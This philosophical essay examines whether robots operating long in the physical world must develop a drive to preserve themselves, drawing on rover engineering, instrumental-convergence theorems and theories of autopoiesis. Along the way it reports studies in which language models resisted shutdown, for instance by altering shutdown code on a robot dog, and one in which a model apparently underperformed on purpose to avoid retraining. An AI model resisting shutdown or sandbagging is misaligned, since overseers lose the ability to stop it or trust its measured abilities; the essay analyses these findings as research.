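# Does long autonomous operation in the physical world force robots to develop a drive to maintain themselves?

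## What is claimed and what would count against it

Long-duration autonomy means that a robot operates without hands-on human care for much longer than one battery charge or one task. Mars rovers and some ocean gliders work this way. Such a machine has to stay charged, keep its parts at a safe temperature, and recover from faults, usually with nobody near enough to help. Some authors infer that any robot acting open-endedly in the physical world must therefore come to value its own continuation, and that it may then resist people who try to switch it off.

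The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, show why the inference needs care. Nights on Mars can fall to −150°C, and NASA says a rover's batteries need to be kept warm through them. Each battery on these rovers had its own control board. *Battery Control Boards for Li-Ion Batteries on Mars Exploration Rovers* (Ewell, Ratnakumar and colleagues, 2004) describes how the board ran thermostat-controlled heaters and disconnected the battery if any cell fell below 2.9 volts. The board did this even while the rover's flight computer was off.

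The other machine is a robot dog, the subject of Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. The researchers gave a large language model (software trained on text, which can also write commands and code) control of the dog and told it to patrol a room. A red button in the room would shut the dog down. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model detected a person pressing the button and acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown code.

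Both machines preserved themselves in a loose sense. But the rover's heaters did what its operators wanted, while the robot dog acted against a person who was entitled to stop it. Neither fact alone settles whether the machine had any stake in continuing to operate.

### The claim in its defenders' words

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) state the claim in its strong form in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, with robots for eldercare, disaster response and space missions in mind. Such a robot is part of the world it acts on, and it drifts toward breakdown unless it maintains itself. They argue that these conditions "necessitate a homeostatic drive to maintain oneself". Homeostasis means keeping internal variables such as temperature or energy within the limits needed to function. Their argument starts from living bodies, and they welcome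 its conclusion because they expect the drive to make robots adaptable and even caring. They also concede that an agent with such a motive "might resist shutdown or correction".

Their wording is inconsistent, though. In the abstract, the conditions "necessitate" the drive, but later they only "can engender" it, and the paper concedes a risk in "introducing self-preservation into artificial agents". If the physical world made the drive inevitable, nobody would need to introduce it. A charitable reading is that engineers can build a robot without the drive, but that it will cope badly with an open-ended environment, which is at least a testable claim.

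### Four kinds of self-preservation

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four different things.

A maintenance function is a built-in routine that keeps hardware within working limits without the robot planning for it. Examples include running a laptop's fan and heating a rover's battery.

A maintenance subgoal is a condition of its own body that a robot seeks because its task needs it. A robot vacuum cleaner breaks off cleaning, finds its dock and charges, because a flat battery picks up no dust. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, sees no panic in this, "just a simple pragmatic return to its recharging station". (Even so, Fisher writes in the same breath that something in the vacuum cleaner makes it "want to stay alive", which shows how easily the language runs ahead of the machine.)

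A self-maintenance drive is a persistent motive to keep oneself running, whatever the current task. Household appliances don't seem to have one. A robot lawnmower might have one if it looked for other ways to stay charged after its owner had paved over the lawn and unplugged the charging dock.

Shutdown resistance means acting to prevent, delay or undo a stop ordered by someone entitled to order it. The definition covers conduct regardless of motive, so it includes a laptop that responds to its owner's shutdown command by installing updates for ten minutes, even though nobody thinks the laptop wants to keep running.

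The word "drive" is easy to misread. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) uses it for subgoals found in a wide variety of goal-seeking systems, "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". A drive in this sense can be just a very common maintenance subgoal that need not outlast the task.

The claim can mean that a long-lived robot must have maintenance functions, maintenance subgoals, a self-maintenance drive, or shutdown resistance. Hardly anyone disputes that such robots need maintenance functions. The claim about subgoals also assumes that they plan or learn. A self-maintenance drive requires a motive that persists after the task ends, and shutdown resistance requires that something in the robot outweigh a legitimate order. Evidence for a weaker claim does not support the stronger ones, so the success of maintenance functions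 such as thermostats would not make shutdown resistance more likely.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a parallel point about the fear that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The third is much stronger than the other two. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Likewise, the usefulness of a charged battery to a robot lawnmower does not imply that the mower will resist when its owner unplugs the charger.

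A machine can reach one level of the scale without reaching those below it. For example, it can resist shutdown without any drive to maintain itself, because being stopped would leave its task undone. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines such a case in software rather than on a robot. The researchers gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. It asked at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it mostly tried to submit its answers early, save its work or inspect the scripts, all of which the researchers counted as non-compliance. When they told it beforehand to accept a shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. When they stated that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in every run, even when they added that the model would be wiped and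 replaced. They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, but they did not rule out such a drive.

Clear instructions do not always prevent shutdown resistance. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. This shows that the resistance is real, but it does not establish the cause.

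In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, one commenter distinguished a narrow form of self-preservation (this shutdown would stop this task) from a general one (a tendency, learned in training, to preserve oneself given the choice), and saw evidence only of the narrow form. Another replied that the narrow form is worrying enough, since a capable system will notice that staying on helps with almost any task. That is a fair reply, but the difference still matters to the person trying to shut the system down, because a drive should persist even after the task is finished or its priorities change, when a subgoal should lapse.

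### Agents, policies and rewards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that. Robotics can use a less demanding definition. For Christov-Moore and colleagues, an agent is anything that takes in observations through sensors, selects an action using a policy, and carries it out through actuators such as motors. The policy is the rule that determines what the robot does based on what it senses. It can be a few lines of code or a large neural network.

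A reward is a number that a learning system receives after each step, and learning adjusts the system's behavior to increase the total over time. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot on a reward for dust collected. Battery charge then affects the reward only by affecting how much dust the robot collects. If the engineers add a second reward for battery charge itself, they have built in something close to a self-maintenance drive by hand. The robot may well keep itself charged afterwards, but long operation in the physical world did not force it to develop that drive.

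A terminal state is one from which the agent can no longer act or recover, such as having a flat battery far from the dock. It is less clear whether being switched off counts. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat a state as terminal from the agent's own perspective even if outsiders could restore the machine. Fisher asks why an AI would fear being turned off if it was confident of being booted up again. The answer may depend largely on whether the robot's predictions include the restart.

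Sources also differ on what counts as long operation. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of methods for keeping machines within safe limits, applies the term long-duration autonomy to tasks that need more than a single battery charge. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) sorts deployed systems by days, months and years. *The STRANDS Project* (2016), a study of mobile robots in everyday environments, uses a stricter measure, total system lifetime, which resets to zero whenever the robot fails beyond recovery or needs unrequested help from an expert. The choice of measure makes a large difference to how long a robot is said to have operated. The project reports that an earlier group of four robots, the CoBots, covered 1,006 kilometres over three years, but in 3,199 separate runs that averaged 23 minutes.

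### Three senses of "force"

The claim that the physical world forces robots to develop a self-maintenance drive can mean that the drive is physically necessary for any robot to last, that it is the likely result of learning or planning over long periods, or that it is part of the definition of an agent. A different kind of objection would count against each version.

The claim of physical necessity is the easiest to refute, since one long-lived robot without the drive is enough. It is also easy to overstate what physics requires. A rover's electronics must stay warm, but that doesn't mean the rover must act to warm them. According to JPL (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory), the Perseverance rover has a generator that runs on the heat of decaying plutonium, and a loop of fluid carries the surplus heat to the electronics. Designers decide how to meet this physical need, and they can meet much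 of it without giving the robot any motive.

The same robot would be only weak evidence against the claim about likely results, because a machine that neither learns nor plans far ahead has no opportunity to acquire a drive in those ways. Testing that claim requires a good number of systems that plan or learn over long periods, have some means of protecting themselves, and receive no reward for survival as such. If they developed drives no more often than similar systems with short tasks, that would count against the claim. A single robot that did develop a drive would not establish a tendency.

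No observation can count against a definition. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) counts a system as an agent only if its processes depend on one another to keep going and it adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it continue to exist. A rover that ran for ten years without this organisation would not be a counterexample, because it would not be an agent under this definition. The paper says that robots are usually called agents only because their parts hold together mechanically and their performance suits an observer or designer. It also lists much less demanding definitions, including Pattie Maes's, on which an agent is a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. An ordinary delivery robot meets that definition with no stake in its own survival. Anyone may use either definition, but it is a mistake to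 derive self-maintenance from the demanding one and then apply the result to every robot that meets the lenient one.

A counterexample to the claim that long autonomy requires a drive for self-maintenance would be a robot that chooses between actions and operates for a long time, strictly measured, in surroundings its designers could not fully foresee. We should also be able to explain its upkeep without a standing motive. The natural test is to take the task away and see whether the robot stops trying to preserve itself. Google DeepMind ran a version of this test in software. When told to shut down after the maths was finished, all three models in the study obeyed every time.

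A defender of the claim may answer that a given robot had too much help from people or that its surroundings were too easy. Both objections are fair if the standard is fixed in advance. It is less fair to reply that the robot's thermostat was already a rudimentary drive. If a thermostat counts as a drive, every long-lived robot has one, and the claim no longer gives a reason to expect robots to resist being switched off.

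### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical and mathematical arguments can show that a drive follows from certain assumptions about an agent, but empirical evidence is needed to show whether any actual robot satisfies those assumptions.

The record of deployed machines bears most directly on the claim that long autonomous operation necessarily produces a drive for self-maintenance. One clear counterexample can refute that claim, and engineers know how these machines maintain themselves because they designed the routines. The record is less useful for predicting what learning systems would become. It is also written in misleading language. NASA describes Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, as setting off to "survive the first night on its own". The helicopter set its thermostat to about 5°F (−15°C) or lower to save its battery.

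Control engineering offers a possible alternative to a self-maintenance drive. *Control Barrier Functions* describes a survivability constraint, a limit written into the controller, such as a minimum battery level, that takes priority over the task. A working controller of this kind shows that the design is possible, but field trials would have to test whether the constraint is enough to keep a robot working in a messy environment.

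Experiments on machines designed to have bodily needs can show what a drive does once someone has built it in, but they are poor evidence that it would have developed on its own.

A language model's motive is hard to establish because the same act can have several causes. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, re-examined a test in which the model DeepSeek R1 underperformed on arithmetic in about 60% of runs, apparently to avoid having abilities removed by further training. When they made the user's wishes clear, the rate fell to about 4%, roughly what they would expect from unintentional errors. *Model Incrimination* (2026) warns more generally that a worrying action can come from confusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes another criticism of such tests, that researchers find the behaviour by deliberately looking for it, so its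 frequency in ordinary use remains unknown.

A robot's pleas are the weakest evidence that it has a drive to maintain itself, because begging is easy to program and a robot can do it without any motive to survive. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* looks back at a 2007 experiment that measured people's reluctance to switch off a robot that begged them not to, and they found it hard.

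## The argument that almost any task requires survival

A robot can have a reason to preserve itself without feeling anything, as long as it has a goal that it cannot reach once it stops working. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off or destroys it, it plays no more chess. Those outcomes are very bad for its goal, so it will act to prevent them. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to any sufficiently powerful system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its software works.

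Omohundro draws on economics to explain why he expects a machine to pursue its goal that consistently. An agent's choices should fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the agent should choose the action with the highest expected number. Otherwise it will waste resources, like a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps buying tickets without ever ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to find and remove such flaws in itself. But this is an argument only for consistency, and a machine could be perfectly consistent while being indifferent to its own survival.

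Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies drives, in the weak sense already described. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the word is unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. Few would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them serves many human goals.

Bostrom gives the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent reach its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is Bostrom's first example. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in a line quoted in an essay from Human Progress: "You can't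 fetch coffee if you're dead." Bostrom allows that designers could build agents that place no value on survival for its own sake, but argues that even these would care about it "instrumentally to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

### How much is survival worth to an inspection robot?

A small calculation shows what "to some degree" can mean. Suppose a robot has 100 time slots, and its only goal is to complete as many inspection rounds of a warehouse as it can. Each round takes one slot, a full battery lasts 10 rounds, and a full recharge takes two slots.

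If the robot never charges, it completes 10 rounds and stops. If it charges whenever the battery runs out, each cycle of 10 rounds and a recharge takes 12 slots. Eight cycles take 96 slots and yield 80 rounds, and the last four slots yield four more, for a total of 84. By spending 16 slots at the charger, the robot completes 74 more rounds. A competent planner would therefore charge, even though nobody gave it instructions about its battery.

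The value of charging depends on the job:

| Job | Rounds without charging | Rounds with charging | Gain from charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, then finished | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 rounds, then finished | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| As many as possible in 100 slots | 10 | 84 | 74 |
| As many as possible in 1,000 slots | 10 | 834 | 824 |

Recharging does not help the robot with the 10-round job, or at the end of a longer one. If the robot had only 96 slots, the eighth recharge would finish just as time ran out, so a planner that only maximized rounds would have no reason to start it, while a robot with a self-maintenance drive would still recharge.

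We can value the robot's whole existence in the same way. By the end of slot 50 it has completed 42 rounds, so destroying itself then would forfeit the remaining 42. Suppose a fire breaks out at that point, and the robot can close a gas valve only by driving into the flames. Given its goals, it should drive in if closing the valve is worth 50 rounds, but stay out and carry on inspecting if it is worth 30. If a second robot can take over immediately, and the goal is for the rounds to get done no matter which robot does them, the first robot loses nothing by being destroyed.

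So the argument is sound for a robot like this one, and long operation strengthens the conclusion. But it establishes only a maintenance subgoal whose strength depends on the task. That subgoal gives the robot no reason to preserve itself once it has nothing left to do.

### What the theorems assume and prove

Two groups of researchers have tried to state the argument mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. The agent spends resources to act in each region, and some actions yield new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always picks the feasible strategy with the highest utility.

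Their theorems concern a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that nothing there directly affects its utility. If the agent can extract resources from this region without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, then every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from the region. The inspection robot's charger is roughly such a place. Using the charger doesn't directly add to the robot's utility, but every strategy that yields 84 rounds involves using it.

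This result is about resources, though, and survival is harder to fit into the model. In the model, the agent is outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can wear it out or break it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes self-preservation "somewhat awkward to analyze". They could represent death by adding a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they call such fixes ad hoc. They also assume that the agent always finds the best strategy, and they say the model is not suited to predicting when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

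Turner, Smith and colleagues deal with shutdown more directly in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use a Markov decision process, which consists of finite sets of states and actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count, and when γ is close to 1 they count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, one that leads only back to itself.

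They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, across a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, because it can only stay in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

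A designer can always give shutdown the highest reward, so no theorem could show that every reward function favours survival. Turner and colleagues instead take a reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the inspection robot can end up in one of three permanent states: switched off, parked at the charger, or parked by the door. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them. With ten permanent states and ten different rewards, it would get the highest reward in a tenth of the possible assignments.

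The general result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For any resting state with at least one reachable alternative, at least half of the reshufflings of the rewards make ending up elsewhere at least as good as ending up there. A robot that ends up elsewhere may still pause in a resting state, such as standing in the middle of a room, and then move on. But it can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so it must avoid shutdown altogether to end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues apply this result to the video game Pac-Man with the usual score removed. For most reward functions, the best policy doesn't let the ghosts catch the player immediately.

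"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. An action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one small example, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 rather than 2/3, but it has only a one in three chance of being optimal under random rewards.

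An engineer who knows the robot's reward learns more from the calculation about rounds and batteries than from the theorem, which describes what to expect when the reward could be almost anything.

### From "would help" to "will pursue"

Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that survival would help many agents to the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reconstructs the argument with one more step: agents that pursue self-preservation are therefore likely to avoid shutdown. (Whether a robot can keep itself working without also blocking its off switch is a further question.)

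Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, may conflict with self-preservation. Even if survival serves one of the agent's goals, we cannot predict which it will put first in such a conflict without knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has.

Whether the inspection robot keeps recharging depends on how its goals are weighted. Suppose its charger is in a nurses' break room, and it also has the goal of not disturbing anyone. Each of its first seven recharges lets it complete 10 more rounds, and the eighth lets it complete four. If a disturbance counts as much as losing five rounds, the robot will go in seven times and then let its battery run flat. If a disturbance counts as much as losing 12 rounds, it will never go in.

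Defenders reasonably reply that adding a second goal does not help if its weight is too small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a version of this, in which an agent that cares somewhat about a region will still strip it of resources whenever the gains elsewhere exceed the most it could lose there. This agrees with Thorstad's objection more than it refutes it, since both make the outcome depend on the weights, and neither shows what the weights will be in a real machine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that a state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, because it may also care a little about the people who live in them.

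In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts the step for a different reason. Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow won't try to become one because it would take a long time and probably fail. Likewise, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own intelligence would delay the milk.

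Gallow then tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets its own degree of desirability, with no bias towards any. In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one preserves her and the other destroys her. When there are more than two options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, but these need not be the acts that preserve her. If Sia is highly disruptive, keeping her running may make the future harder to predict than ending her would.

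This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result because the two models cover different kinds of decision. In Gallow's one-off decision, Sia chooses between two acts and may have desires about each act and everything that follows from it. Turner and colleagues model a sequence of choices, in which staying on lets the agent pick the best of several places to end up. Gallow also considers sequences, and finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later, as well as one towards keeping one's present desires. Gallow warns that having more choices later is not the same as surviving, although the two can overlap. I expect them to overlap a good deal for a robot whose alternative is a flat battery.

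### Do the theorems apply to trained machines?

Counting reshuffled rewards is evidence about actual machines only if those machines could easily have ended up with the reshuffled rewards. Thorstad's paper on power-seeking, mentioned earlier, argues that often they could not. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not get that preference by luck. Upbringing shaped it, as training shapes a machine's values. Adding blackmail and murder to that person's options increases the number of reshufflings that favour a crime, but it hardly makes a crime more likely.

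Thorstad also challenges the counting method by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states amount to much the same thing. In the second case, the number of states matters little, so it is unclear why it should matter so much that shutdown is only one state.

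Defenders have tried to show that the argument applies to trained policies as well as optimal ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a broad class of decision-makers, including non-optimal ones, tends to seek states with more options if they can be redirected towards different goals.

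Krakovna and Kramar gave a different argument in 2023, which Thorstad reconstructs. During training, an agent encounters only some of the states it may later meet, so many reward functions fit its training equally well. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these. Suppose the agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go on to other new states. For every reward function that makes shutdown best, there is another that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent is just as likely to have learned this second function, under which shutdown is no longer best if the agent gives enough weight to the future. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

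Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that trained machines will accept shutdown. What they have learned might generalise towards accepting shutdown or resisting it, and the language models that Schlatter et al. tested had evidently not all learned to stop when told. *The Veto Variable* reports that Turner has since cautioned that trained policies do not in general optimise reward, which is a reason not to predict their behaviour directly from a theorem about optimal policies.

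### Natural selection as the source of survival motives

The essay from Human Progress rejects the thesis more completely. It argues that organisms have a persistent urge to stay alive because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced, and that intelligence alone does not produce this urge. People expect the urge in machines because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew had evolved. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and it won't resist if someone switches it off just before checkmate.

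The chess program is a weaker counterexample than it looks because it searches only through moves on a board, and its search does not cover being unplugged. Omohundro's chess robot can predict what happens if someone unplugs it and can act on that prediction. The robot dog that interfered with its own shutdown had not evolved by natural selection either, although the essay would probably attribute its behaviour to the human writing in the model's training data. The evolutionary account is more persuasive about a self-maintenance drive, which persists across tasks, than about a maintenance subgoal, which needs only planning. The essay accepts that unsupervised competition among self-copying machines could produce such a drive.

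It also recommends giving machines goals that apply only while they are running. The inspection robot example suggests that this could work, but that the goal must be worded carefully. Suppose the robot's score is the number of rounds it completes per slot of operation. Stopping at slot 50 doesn't lower its score, since 42 rounds in 50 slots and 84 in 100 both come to 0.84. But its best plan is to stop for good after 10 rounds, before it ever has to charge, which gives it a perfect score of 1.

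### What a physical body adds

None of these arguments requires a body. Omohundro's chess player could be a program on a server, and Turner and colleagues describe their agent only in terms of states and the transitions between them. But a body changes what self-preservation involves. Omohundro expects machines to harden themselves physically and to keep their data and copies of themselves in several places, because damage is usually local. Bostrom notes that software agents that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates need not care much about preserving any particular physical object. A robot that can do neither loses more when its only body breaks.

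A robot's body also needs upkeep. The inspection robot faces a choice about its own maintenance every 10 rounds, and each recharge takes two slots away from its work. A program on a server may never face such a choice, because it can run for months while other people pay for the electricity and replace the disks. A robot that ignored its battery when planning would do its job badly, and this is the best reason to expect maintenance subgoals in robots that plan over long periods.

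Even so, designers can remove much of a robot's need to look after itself, as they did with the heating of the Perseverance rover. If a cable in the warehouse floor powered the inspection robot as it moved, the robot could complete 100 rounds without planning when to charge. A robot like this that does have to plan for its battery still values its body only because it has rounds left to do.

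## Arguments from living bodies to machines

Under the argument from goals, a robot has a reason to maintain itself only while it has something left to do. Living things maintain themselves without having been given a task. A bacterium takes in food, repairs itself and swims away from poisons. Some biologists and philosophers hold that the bacterium is an agent only because it maintains itself in this way. If they are right, and if a robot in the physical world is in the same position as a bacterium, a drive to maintain itself might result from having a body.

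### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis in the early 1970s, from the Greek for "self" and "making". It means the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. The standard example is a single cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell make the enzymes that speed up those reactions, along with the molecules of the cell's membrane, which would decay without replacement if the reactions stopped. The membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. If it stayed torn, they would drift into the surrounding water and the reactions would stop.

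A rover contains loops too. Its battery powers its computer, and its computer controls how the battery charges. But the battery does not make the computer, and neither of them makes the chassis. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) recounts how Kant drew this distinction in the eighteenth century. The parts of a living thing exist for one another's sake and also produce one another. The parts of a watch exist for one another's sake too, since the spring is there to turn the hands, but the spring does not produce the hands.

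The philosopher Hans Jonas compared animals with target-seeking torpedoes, which also sense the world and steer by what they sense. He argued that a torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". It must constantly take in matter and energy to remain what it is, so it always has something at stake. Jonas held that every creature's most basic concern is to continue existing.

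Froese and Ziemke apply this to robots. A robot that runs out of power remains the same system, and they note that engineers design for this because nobody wants a machine that falls apart when its battery is flat. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, make the same point about phones. Programmers can make a phone beep more and more urgently as its battery runs down, but a phone that "dies" will work normally once its owner recharges it.

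The phone lacks what is usually called precariousness, the condition of a system that falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three types of fragility within precariousness: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They illustrate these with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a simple computer simulation called the Game of Life. If we take the three terms in their ordinary senses, a rover has systemic and thermodynamic fragility, since a fall could wreck the whole system and it runs down without energy. But its processes do not need one another to exist, so it lacks processual fragility. Its wheels, for example, stay intact when the camera fails.

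Frozen human embryos weaken Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines. Fertility clinics store them for years with their metabolism almost stopped, and many develop normally after thawing. The ability to stop and start again therefore cannot be the whole difference between a robot and an organism. A defender of Jonas can reply that the embryo built its own cells, while a factory built the robot. That difference is real, but it concerns how each was made more than what it has at stake while it is stopped.

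Froese and Ziemke also admit that their central claim, that a meaningful point of view depends on this precarious way of existing, does not follow by logical necessity. They recommend it because it makes a theory of life and mind more coherent.

### What else an agent needs

Autopoiesis is all or nothing. If a cell can survive at any temperature between 10°C and 40°C, nothing in the definition makes 25°C better for it than 39°C, as long as it is still producing itself. Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) fills this gap with adaptivity, the ability to detect whether one is moving towards or away from the edge of the range in which one can survive, and to act to reverse direction when necessary. In warming water, an adaptive cell at 38°C would move somewhere cooler before it failed, while a merely robust cell would stay where it was.

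A rover's battery heater also acts before the battery gets too cold, so it may look adaptive. Froese and Ziemke would reply that engineers chose the temperature limit. They accept that researchers can build this weaker kind of adaptivity into machines and learn from it, and they describe simulated robots that regulate themselves this way. But they hold that things matter to a system only if its limits arise from its self-production.

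Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition of agency has already come up, require an agent to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system does things as well as undergoing them. This need not take much energy. A gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with tiny movements of its wings.
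- **Normativity.** The system regulates what it does according to some norm, so that it can do well or badly.

They argue that even a protocell, a chemical compartment much simpler than a modern cell, can meet all three. They also say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms, so an artificial agent might have it too.

They defend the individuality condition with a regress. If a robot counts as an individual only because an observer treats it as one, something must also make the observer an individual. If that always takes another observer, the regress never ends, so something must mark itself off as an individual without help. The argument shows that some individuals must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must. A living engineer could mark herself off and then be the observer who makes a robot count as an individual.

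### Acting unaided and producing oneself

*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016), a thesis on the origin of life, distinguishes the behavioural and constitutive dimensions of autonomous agents. Behavioural autonomy is acting without help, which is what people mean when they call a robot autonomous. Constitutive autonomy is producing oneself, which is what Maturana and Varela's successors mean when they call a cell autonomous. A system can have one kind of autonomy without the other.

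| System | Acts unaided? | Produces itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |
| Very simple self-producing chemical system | Hardly | Yes |
| Mars rover | For long stretches | No |
| Remote-controlled toy car | No | No |

The robot EcoBot-II is a good test of the distinction. Its designers meant it to run on unrefined biomass, which microbes in its onboard fuel cells turn into electricity. Froese and Ziemke imagine a version that gathers enough biomass to keep itself foraging indefinitely, which would give it an impressive degree of behavioural autonomy. They still deny that it would have a metabolism in the sense that living things do, because the need to keep its energy level up comes from its design. They acknowledge that the foraging and the microbes would depend on each other, but the robot would not produce its own motors.

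In robotics, "long-duration autonomy" refers to behaviour, and more years of that behaviour do not amount to self-production. Froese, Ziemke and the others argue that an agent must maintain itself. This is a claim about what agency requires, so it does not imply that a machine becomes an agent if it runs for long enough.

By these criteria, a rover's upkeep serves its builders' purposes. Its heaters protect its batteries because scientists want data from Mars. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, follow earlier writers in saying that a user or designer normally gives an artefact its function, while an organism's parts function by helping to keep it going. They add, as earlier versions of the argument often did not, that this difference is one dimension among several and is not enough by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine.

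Froese and Ziemke think constitutive autonomy would be very hard to engineer. Designing the robot directly would not work, because the designer would then have determined what it is, and neither would simulated evolution, because it needs ready-made individuals to select among. The designer would have to create surroundings in which an agent forms by itself. Life took something like 500 million years to do this on the early Earth, according to Shirt-Ediss. People build robots by combining parts that were developed separately, but Shirt-Ediss doubts that a working cell could have arisen that way, from membranes, metabolism and genetic material that developed separately and came together late on.

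Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, tried the indirect route in software. They used Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which each square of a grid changes according to its neighbours. It starts with no bodies or sensors. The researchers added obstacles, and a search program repeatedly picked a spot on the grid and adjusted the rules and the starting pattern so that a compact pattern would reach it. Moving patterns found by hand often broke up when they hit the obstacles. The search found patterns that held together, steered around obstacles and survived disturbances they had not met during the search, such as collisions with one another.

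This is some evidence that self-maintaining individuals can arise in a medium that starts without any, but it gives little support to the idea that robots will become such individuals through long use. The researchers searched for rules that would produce patterns able to survive, and most random rules produced none. The patterns also had no physical bodies, and someone could pause the simulation and resume it later without harming them. Hamon and colleagues remark that self-maintenance is often not a problem for a robot, because its body hardly changes except when something damages it.

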